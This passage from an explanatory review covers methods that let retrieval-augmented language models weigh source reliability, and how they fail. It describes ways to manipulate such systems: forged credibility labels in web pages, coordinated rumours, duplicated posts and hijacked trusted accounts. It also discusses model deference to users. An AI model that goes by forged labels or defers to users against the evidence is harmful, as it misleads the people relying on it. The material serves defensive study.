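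Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources that mixed true and false documents in different proportions. It did better than simple voting and ordinary RAG, and nearly as well as a version that knew each source's true reliability. Querying every source would take many model calls, so RA-RAG queries them from most to least reliable and stops when it has four relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

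They also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates for two politicians were 0.175 and 0.539, close to the 0.165 and 0.606 calculated from a fact-checking site's verdicts. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure was 0.738. Recent posts were harder to check because fewer other sources had covered them.

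The vote works best when unreliable sources make different mistakes. If many of them repeat the same rumour, the program may count the rumour as the correct answer and raise their weights. The system also returns only the winning answer, so a user can't tell a narrow vote from a unanimous one unless the developer adds that information.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate the credibility of each document instead of each source, and they need no test questions. A program converts the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distances between them. It assumes that a hypothetical true document lies close to most of the others, and gives higher scores to documents that seem closer to it. With three documents, A, B and C, the estimated distance from A to the truth is

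(distance AB + distance AC − distance BC) / 2

All of these distances are squared. If A and B are 2 apart and each is 5 from C, the estimated distance from the truth is 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. The score is one divided by this estimate, so A and B each score four times as high as C. The calculation would be the same if A and B repeated a falsehood and C corrected it. If A and B were copies of one post, the distance between them would be zero, so their estimates would also be zero and their scores would be infinite.

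Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but argue that this is rare in practice. When they replaced the correct answer in up to 80% of the documents with another word of the same type, the method still did better than a competing one. This result doesn't contradict their warning, because changing one word probably moves a document very little on their measure, and the false documents did not necessarily agree on the same wrong answer.

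One version of CrEst adds the scores to the prompt as credibility labels, prompts the model several times with different sets of scores, and picks the most typical answer. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 1.8 to 7.0 points on four sets of questions. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several answers, because the ordinary model answered only once. A second version adjusts the model's attention to each document and had smaller gains of 0.5 to 5.4 points.

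### How the fixes can fail

A model that has learned to trust labels will also trust wrong ones. In Pan and colleagues' format, the label is ordinary text at the start of a document, such as "High credibility of text", so a misleading web page could include the same words. Their tests did not include forged labels, so it is unclear how often the trained models would trust them. A developer could reduce the risk by removing such phrases from retrieved pages and by training on some examples in which a highly rated document is wrong. RA-RAG has a similar weakness because it estimates reliability in advance. If someone takes over a trusted account, its posts keep their high weight until the next update.

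Training against overconfidence can make a model hedge too much. Reversing some of the human preferences so that hedged responses are preferred would reward hedges whether or not the source was uncertain, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it could introduce new biases. A better reward would penalize any difference in certainty between a summary and its source, whether the summary is more or less certain.

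Unnecessary hedges hurt people's decisions, but people may recover from them more easily than from false confidence. In a game that Zhou and colleagues designed, people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question or look it up. In the first 20 rounds, the AI hedged five correct answers for one group and confidently gave five wrong answers to another. After that, its wording was always a good guide. The first group averaged 66% in the misleading rounds and 98% in the later ones, while the second averaged 76% and then 86%. Each group began with 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

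Finally, a change that makes a model less gullible can also make it less useful. Shapira and colleagues compared their pruned version of Llama with the original model under a system prompt that warned against deferring to the user. The prompt reduced deference from 57.4% to 21.8%, much more than pruning did, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, the exam benchmark, from 57.0% to 35.9%. Pruning left accuracy at 57.7%. A developer who measured only deference would have chosen the prompt. Measuring general accuracy as well would have favored pruning, but neither measurement shows whether the model still accepts corrections from a textbook.
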